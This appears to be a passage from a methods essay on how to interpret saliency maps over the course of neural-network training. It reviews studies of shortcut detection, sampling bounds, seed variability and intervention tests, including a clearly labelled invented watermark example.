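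The existence of these saddles is a general result, but Zhang and colleagues worked out how training moves between them mainly for simplified two-layer networks. They stress that the same architecture can learn smoothly with different starting weights or data. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) extend part of the theory to deep networks with small starting weights. They show that along the best route away from the first saddle, a single direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers, though the guaranteed margin grows only as the fourth root of a layer's depth.

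A series of saliency maps looks different depending on whether the network learns a cue gradually or abruptly. If learning is gradual, the cue brightens from the first checkpoint onwards, and its measured onset depends heavily on the threshold. For the weak cue in the one-layer model, raising the threshold from 10% to 50% of the target delays the onset from step 11 to step 69. If learning is abrupt, the cue stays near its untrained level, brightens over a few checkpoints and then levels off. In the two-layer model, the same change of threshold delays the onset by less than a third, from step 351 to step 461. A series with only one dark map and one bright map can't distinguish gradual from abrupt learning.

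A cue's weight can also grow during a plateau without the growth being visible. In the two-layer model, the strong cue's weight increases a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, in about the first 23 steps, but the cue would still look black on a map with an ordinary brightness scale. Plotting the unscaled values on a logarithmic axis would show the rise, unless noise from the network's other random weights obscures it.

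Language model researchers have had a related debate about sudden new abilities. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that some attribute the jumps to measures such as accuracy, which show no improvement until performance passes a certain level. Others have found jumps on continuous measures as well. In saliency maps, the share of the brightest pixels inside a box can mislead in the same way, because it can jump when a steadily brightening cue becomes brighter than its surroundings. The region's unscaled brightness is a useful check.

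*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes another way to detect stages. Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to list the properties of various animals and plants. It first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. At each stage, they estimated how giving one example more weight would change the loss on another. Giving a dog example more weight helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hurt once it was separating mammals from birds. These effects peaked as the network began to learn a new distinction.

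Lee and colleagues then removed examples for short periods of training. Removal did the most damage when the estimated influence was greatest. A similar experiment could test an onset estimated from a series of saliency maps. If the maps suggest that a classifier begins to use the bell between epochs 2 and 5, hiding the bells during those epochs should delay its use of them more than hiding them for the same number of epochs later.

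Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025) note in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks* that training slows near saddle points, so gradient descent can make a network appear to try one strategy and then another without any explicit notion of a strategy. None of these models includes delayed rewards, so they cannot by themselves explain the order in which a network begins to use the ball, paddle and tunnel in Breakout.

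### Features that the output does not use

A network can contain a feature before its output depends on it. In the two-layer model, u determines how strongly the hidden layer responds to a cue, and v determines how much that response affects the output. If u is 1 and v is 0, a probe on the hidden layer recovers the cue perfectly, but the gradient map is dark because it shows the product uv, which is 0. Similarly, the untrained AlexNet's activations already encoded the colour of every shape, although the network had learned nothing about which colours went with which labels.

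A linear probe at each checkpoint can show when a feature becomes available to later layers, and maps of the class score, backed by interventions, can show when the output starts to depend on it. Kendiukhov warns that a successful probe does not show that a network uses the information, and that a powerful probe may even compute the property itself. Probing the untrained network gives a baseline for both problems. Without that baseline, training would seem to be what makes colour decodable in AlexNet, when a probe can already decode it before training.

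The two dates depend on each other. The update to u is proportional to v, so training cannot improve the first layer's response to the cue while v is zero. The update to v is proportional to u, so the output can start using a cue immediately if the first layer already detects it. In a larger network, the output may also use a feature for one class before it uses it for another. For example, an ear detector that developed for dogs might exist long before the cat score depends on it.

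Late in training, a gap can reopen between the cues a network encodes and the cues its answers follow. Qiu and colleagues measured both how far a network's answers followed each cue and how well a retrained last layer could recover it. When the shortcut was reliable, a retrained last layer could still recover it after the answers had come to follow the correct rule. Retraining the last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label made the answers more accurate, mainly by shrinking the weights from the shortcut's neurons; the neurons themselves did not change. After this retraining, a map of the class score should grow darker over the shortcut, while an LRP map made with the z⁺-rule, which mostly reflects the earlier layers, might hardly change.

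## What a few images can establish, and how to test the rest

Suppose a paper shows saliency maps for five photographs of dogs, each bright on the head, and concludes that the network has learned to recognise dogs by their faces. The conclusion could be wrong even if all five maps are accurate. The network might use something else about the head, such as its colour. The maps for most other dogs might look different, and a second training run might produce a network that relies on the body. Readers who expect to see a face may also overlook a collar in the bright area.

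### One region, several properties

A network could produce the same bright patch over a dog's head whether it used the fur texture, the colour, the shape of the eyes or the head's position in the frame. Maps of more dogs would not show which one it used, because nearly every dog's head has all four. Google PAIR's demonstration includes a classifier that relies on the animal's colour to tell cats from dogs. Its maps highlight the face and body, which could reassure someone that the classifier was working as intended.

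To find out which property matters, researchers have to change one and keep the rest. Grey copies of the photographs, for example, lose the colour but keep the texture, the eyes and the position. If the network still recognises the dogs, it does not need colour. If it fails, it may need colour, or it may fail only because it was never trained on grey photographs. It is therefore worth trying other natural fur colours too.

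Another approach is to give the property its own input channel. In a second experiment, besides the one with watermarked cats and dogs, Clark and colleagues did this for lightness by coding each picture as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles, and in one version of the data they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this version clearly used lightness. The probability that they ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly was 0.97 on pictures with the same pattern, but 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Yet with four of the five mapping methods, the lightness channel's share of the map mostly followed the brightness of the test picture, even for networks whose training data gave them no reason to use lightness.

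Even a region that affects the answer may carry no information about the class. Suppose one pixel records s + n and a second records only n, where s distinguishes dogs from cats and n is haze from a watermark. The best output is the first pixel minus the second, which leaves s. A gradient map without signs gives both pixels the same brightness, although the second pixel alone can't distinguish dogs from cats. Statisticians call an input like the second pixel a suppressor. Clark and colleagues point out that a network that uses a watermark in this way has not learned a shortcut, and that "correcting" it could make it less accurate.

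Similar maps can also come from different calculations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared networks before and after randomising some of their layers, using both their saliency maps and the routes it traced backwards from the output. For individual images, the similarity of the maps was almost unrelated to the similarity of the routes, with rank correlations between −0.19 and 0.19.

### How much a sample of images can rule out

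Let q be the share of all images whose maps lack the pattern. If someone draws n images at random, the chance that every one shows the pattern is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random images, all showing the pattern | Share of images that may still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

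If all five maps are bright on the head, almost half of the dogs could still have some other kind of map. With 50 out of 50, that upper bound falls to 5.8%, although a single exception raises it to 9.1%. The formula also applies to absence. If none of 50 randomly chosen maps at epoch 2 is bright on the bell, up to 5.8% of the images could still have maps that are.

The images must be sampled independently from the set the claim is about. Fifty consecutive frames of Breakout may provide little more evidence than one, because the ball hardly moves between them. Dog photos chosen at random from a test set support a claim about that test set, but not about photos other people took elsewhere.

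Hand-picked images don't support such a bound. Suppose only 10% of the maps are bright on the head. Someone who looks through 100 random maps has a 98% chance of finding at least five that are, enough to fill a figure. Five maps drawn at random would all be bright on the head only once in 100,000 attempts. A reader can't tell from the figure whether the maps were hand-picked or drawn at random. Hand-picked maps do show that the pattern exists, and one suspicious map is enough reason to run a test.

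According to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), papers on detecting AI-made pictures typically show a few maps as illustration. Readers then can't tell an informative map from one that is bright where such maps are usually bright, such as the centre. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) notes a similar problem with fake speech, where explanations from a handful of recordings may not hold up on large datasets.

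### One training run is one sample

All the maps from one run depend on the same weights, so maps of a thousand images from that run do not show how another run would turn out. If two runs out of two show a pattern, then by the same formula up to 78% of runs could still lack it.

*Identifying preflare spectral features using explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes methods for recognising the light that precedes a solar flare, which the researchers first tested on an artificial task. They took 700,000 spectra, which are curves of brightness against wavelength, and made a copy of each with a small disturbance at the centre. A convolutional network was trained to distinguish the copies from the originals, so the disturbance was the only useful cue. At first, the Grad-CAM map highlighted an arbitrary place to one side. After 50 weight updates it highlighted part of the disturbance.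 Eventually it highlighted only the disturbance, and accuracy was 100%.

When the researchers trained the network two separate times, both networks were almost perfect but their maps differed, so the maps are a less clean record of a network finding a cue than they appear. In each map, the bright area covered the disturbance unevenly, and some brightness remained on the spectrum's main lines, which were identical in the two classes. The paper's explanation is that a network that has found part of the disturbance already answers correctly, so training hardly pushes it to use the rest. Grad-CAM averages gradients, which may have contributed to the leftover brightness, although the researchers report similar results from a second method, expected gradients.

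To address this, the researchers averaged the maps of many networks, which made the bright area symmetrical but did not fully clear the main lines. For the real flare data, they trained 50 networks, then chose nine whose average map was close to that of all 50. Averaging makes sense for finding where the useful information lies in the spectrum, but it is less suitable for describing what a network learned. If half of the networks used the left side of the disturbance and half used the right, the average would cover both sides even though no single network used both.

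In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks to separate the sources of randomness in training. The networks in one pool differed only in their starting weights, in another only in the order of the batches, and in a third only in which units dropout switched off. In a fourth pool, all three varied. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy within a pool was at most half a percentage point.

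They compared maps from pairs of networks that gave the same answer for an image, counting how many of the highest-scoring inputs the two maps shared. They concluded that equally accurate networks can rely on different features. Starting weights generally caused the most disagreement on tables of numbers, but on pictures the sources of disagreement differed less in their effects. They also caution that low overlap does not prove that two networks work differently. The measure is so strict that a thin bright outline can lose most of its overlap by shifting one pixel.

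The disagreement can be greater. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) trained vision transformers, which are not convolutional, on data designed to favour certain kinds of map. In one setting, three runs that differed only in their seed produced all three patterns the paper distinguishes: aligned, inverted and unexplainable.

Some differences between saliency maps come from the mapping method rather than the network. SHAP, for example, estimates each input's contribution from random samples, so it can give different maps for the same network and image, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains. With a method like this, researchers should compute the map several times at one checkpoint before interpreting differences between checkpoints or runs.

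Stable maps can be wrong too. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* compared the weights in a speech network's attention mechanism with the measured effects of interventions. They agreed fairly well on one task, with a correlation of 0.62, but on another the correlation was −0.28, too weak to distinguish from zero. The attention map was stable on both.

### Shortcuts that the viewer does not suspect

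A viewer who already suspects that the network relies on a hospital tag will look for the tag on the map. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder case, in which the viewer has no particular cue in mind.

They used X-rays of hands, labelled by stage of bone development, X-rays of knees, labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three cues to pictures from a single class in each collection: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a trained network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had not assigned to the cue's class and counted how often the answer changed to that class. Networks whose answers changed more than 85% of the time counted as shortcut networks, and those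 below 10% for every class and cue counted as normal.

They then compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for gradient maps of the hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on pictures with the cue, and an ideal map of the cue alone | 0.65 | 0.21 |
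| Shortcut and normal networks on pictures with the cue | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Shortcut and normal networks on pictures without the cue | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The maps are some help with the tag when the viewer knows about it and has tagged pictures to look at. They are little help with the blur, which has no outline of its own and covers the whole background.

The maps also gave false alarms. On tagged hand X-rays, the normal network did not rely on the tag, yet its maps had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map of the tag, close to the shortcut network's 0.65. For the dog breeds, the normal network scored higher than the shortcut network, 0.76 to 0.71. These results fit well with Clark and colleagues' later finding that maps highlight conspicuous marks regardless of training. Some of the similarity may come from dark areas, which many maps share.

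The last row of the table covers a viewer with no tagged pictures. The two networks' maps did differ, with a similarity of 0.37, so they contained some trace of the shortcut. But the maps of two normal networks with different seeds might differ as much, and an inspector usually has only one network. The maps from guided backpropagation were more alike, at 0.75, and would have given even less warning.

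Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using the classifier. The researchers warned one of two groups, chosen at random, about possible shortcuts.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
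|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

These are median ratings. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the shortcut network conclusively. That is fair, but SmoothGrad lowered the median from 4 to 3, so its maps may have raised some doubt. Adding a warning did not lower it further. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the network. Concept scores measure how a class score responds to a concept the user has defined with example pictures, so they can reveal reliance on a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

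*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more hopefully that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation on this task. However, a person looking at a single network's maps might not notice a difference that the score can detect between networks with and without a shortcut.

### Where maps did expose a shortcut

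The best-known success is Lapuschkin and colleagues' study of horse classifiers. About a fifth of the horse pictures in Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, had a copyright tag near the bottom. One of the two classifiers the researchers examined, an older kind that summarises the statistics of small patches, had LRP maps that were brightest on the tag. When they removed the tag, this classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse.

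The other classifier, a convolutional network, gave virtually the same output with and without the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the tag had little effect because the network had already learned what such animals look like from earlier training on ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses.

But the convolutional network had its own shortcut. To make photographs square, the researchers had filled the extra space by repeating the border pixels, and in pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky. They inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing that the network used the padding. They found out only when they applied SpRAy, a clustering method that sorts the maps of a whole dataset into groups. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that maps can expose a cue nobody suspected, but finding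 this one took many maps and an automatic way of sorting them.

Clark and colleagues dispute the maps' value as evidence in the horse case. In their own experiment, with the same LRP settings, watermarks were bright in the maps whatever the training data, and brightest for networks trained without them. They also reversed the coding of brightness, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed just as well, but with Gradient SHAP and one of the two forms of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the area's relevance instead of raising it. On this account, the horse maps were bright at the tag largely because the tag was conspicuous, and the real evidence that the classifier used it comes from the edited pictures.

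A test with a cleaner cue favours the maps. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a coloured 5 by 5 square to the corner of every picture in a set of handwritten digits. They trained one network with a fixed colour for each digit and another with random colours. On pictures with the fixed colours, the first network classified 99.6% correctly and the second 98.1%. They automatically scored the gradient map for every test picture by recording whether the map's brightest pixel lay on the digit.

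It did so in 69.9% of the maps from the network trained with random colours, but in only 4.8% of those from the network trained with fixed colours. For the random-colour network, the brightest pixel was never in the square, although the square was as conspicuous as before. So a visible mark does not always dominate a map. This result may differ from Clark and colleagues' because of the cue. Bang and colleagues' square was separate from the digit and always matched the label, while the watermark was translucent, lay over part of the photograph and matched the label only 80% of the time. The mapping methods also differed.

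Bang and colleagues' scoring requires only an outline of what should matter, in this case the digit, so nobody has to guess the shortcut first. A low score is a reason to look elsewhere in the picture. The scoring would miss a shortcut on the digit itself, such as the colour of the ink.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) tests for cues that people cannot see by comparing three networks. The first is the suspect network, such as a chest X-ray classifier that might use the patient's sex. The second has the same task but trains on data balanced by sex, and the third learns to predict sex. For each network, the method divides the images into regions and ranks them by relevance over the whole test set. If the suspect network's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is,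 the suspect network may be using sex as a shortcut.

On faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the measures were stable across seeds and reflected how strongly the shortcut was associated with the label in training. The evidence is still a correlation between maps. A researcher has to suspect that the network uses sex as a shortcut, but doesn't have to know where in the image sex shows.

### Five tests to run at every checkpoint

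A suspected cue can be tested directly at the same checkpoints as the maps. Most of these tests take little compute. For example, testing 200 pictures and four altered versions of each at 50 checkpoints takes 50,000 forward passes, a small fraction of what a series of blur maps needs. Recording the change in the class scores as well as the final answer helps, because a cue can shift the scores long before it changes any answers.

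Researchers can test whether the network's answer depends on the cue by covering it and comparing the effect with that of covering an equal area elsewhere. But a covered picture is unnatural, and the network may react to the patch itself. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that covering pixels with a fixed value can confound the results, and that they also depend on the size of the covered pieces and on whether researchers track the predicted class or the true one. Filling the gap with plausible background, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag, reduces the problem.

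A network may also be using a cue even if covering it doesn't change the answer. If the bell and the face are each enough for the answer "cat", covering only one changes nothing, so the test has to cover them both separately and together. Parts of a single cue can be redundant in the same way. In Google PAIR's demonstration, a large black box over the watermark changed the answer, but small boxes did not reveal its influence because each left most of the watermark visible.

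Moving a cue tests whether its effect depends on its location. If a watermark still affects the network's answer after it is moved from the lower left corner to the upper right, the network responds to the watermark itself. If the effect disappears, the network does not respond to the watermark everywhere, but it may still rely on it in the lower left corner, where it appeared in training. The same caution applies to the tunnels that Atrey and colleagues moved in Breakout.

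Transplanting the cue to another class tests whether it is enough to change the answer. Adebayo and colleagues' count is a transplant test:

score = (pictures whose answer changes to the cue's class) / (pictures that the network did not assign to that class before)

The denominator of this fraction changes during training as the network's answers change, so it is better to use the same images at every checkpoint. A transplanted cue may fail to change the network's answer because the pasted copy has different edges or brightness from the original. It may also change the answer for the wrong reason, since any strange object can disturb a network. Pasting in a different mark of the same size is a useful control. The real cue should move answers to its own class, not just away from the correct one.

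Putting two cues in conflict shows which one the network follows, as with Park and colleagues' pictures of one object with another object's texture. Bang and colleagues did this by shuffling the colours of the squares, and the shortcut network's accuracy fell to 46.1%. If it had followed colour alone, it would have been right about 10% of the time, because a random colour matches one digit in ten. An accuracy of 46.1% is consistent with following the colour in about 59% of the pictures and reading the digit correctly in 98% of the rest. Yet the brightest pixel was in the square in 93.7% of the maps. The maps correctly identified the shortcut but overstated how much the network's answers depended on it.

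When two cues conflict, the one that doesn't match the network's answer may still have some influence. A network that always picks the class matching the texture might do so with less confidence when the object belongs to a different class, which is another reason to record the scores. Conflict pictures can also be so odd that the network's answer matches neither cue, and those cases should stay in the count.

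Probing the inner layers tests whether the network has a feature for the cue. The network may not use a cue that a probe can decode, as with colour in the untrained AlexNet. Achara and colleagues cite clinical studies in which networks encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. A failed probe doesn't prove that the cue is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that a later layer could extract nonlinearly.

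### A watermark that brightens before it changes any answers

In this invented example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the training set have a watermark. At each checkpoint, the researchers measure the watermark's relative relevance in 50 randomly chosen dog pictures that have it. They also paste the watermark onto 200 randomly chosen cat pictures that lack it and count how many answers change from "cat" to "dog". As a control, they repeat the pasting test with an unfamiliar logo of the same size.

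| Epoch | Relative relevance | Changed by the watermark | Changed by the logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 3% | 3% |
| 8 | 4.1 | 31% | 3% |
| 12 | 4.2 | 58% | 4% |

The researchers set the thresholds beforehand at a relative relevance of 3 and at 10% of answers changed. The onset is epoch 3 by relative relevance and epoch 8 by answers changed, and the last checkpoint before epoch 8 is at epoch 5. At least four explanations fit these numbers.

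The watermark may have pushed the scores towards "dog" from epoch 3, but too weakly to change many answers. If the cat score typically leads by 3 points, a watermark that adds 1 point to the dog score changes few answers, while one that adds 4 changes many. If so, the map was right, and the transplant test detected the effect late because it measured only answers, not scores.

A second possibility is that the early filters had become sensitive to sharp edges in general. The watermark would then be bright in the epoch 3 saliency map because its edges are sharp, and the network would have learned to connect it with dogs only later.

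The network may also have been using the watermark as a suppressor, to remove the haze from the fur underneath. Pasting the watermark onto a cat would then change little, because the network would subtract it. By epoch 8, the network would have learned the shortcut as well.

Finally, the watermark might at first have influenced the network only in pictures that already looked somewhat like dogs. The transplant test used pictures of cats, so it would have missed this.

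Training a second network with the watermark on half of the cats and half of the dogs would help narrow down these explanations. If its maps also brighten at epoch 3, edges or suppression are more likely, since that network had no shortcut to learn. If only the first network's maps brighten, the researchers can compare its scores with and without the watermark. If the watermark slightly favors "dog" in any image, pasting it onto cats would raise the epoch 3 network's dog score relative to its cat score. If the watermark counts only alongside other signs of a dog, pasting it onto cats would do little, but removing it from dogs would lower their dog scores.

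Without those checks, the researchers can say that the watermark became bright on the maps between epochs 2 and 3 and that the answers for cats began to follow it between epochs 5 and 8, but not that the network learned the shortcut at epoch 3.

### The least a report should state

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports more about its saliency maps than most application papers do. It tests the maps on 200 pictures by removing and restoring pixels in order of their brightness on the map, and compares the results with those from a random order. It also checks that the maps collapse when the upper layers have random weights. It gives the maps' resolution, a grid of 14 by 14 cells that each cover 16 by 16 pixels, and warns that they cannot show the boundaries between fingers.

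A report on a training series needs some further details. At a minimum, it should state:

- how the researchers chose the images, how many they used and how many showed the pattern
- how many runs they trained, with the result of each, including runs in which the pattern never appeared
- which checkpoints they examined, and what the untrained network's maps looked like
- the mapping method and its settings, the output it explains, the finest detail it can show and any rescaling
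- the same measurement for a control region or object
- which interventions they ran at which checkpoints, or that they ran none

In the invented watermark example, the result comes from one run, and the relevance figures are averages over 50 random dog pictures. Pasting the watermark onto 200 random cat pictures changed the network's answer for 3% of them at epoch 5 and 31% at epoch 8. Pasting the logo changed 3% at both epochs. The researchers did not train a second network with the watermark balanced between the classes.
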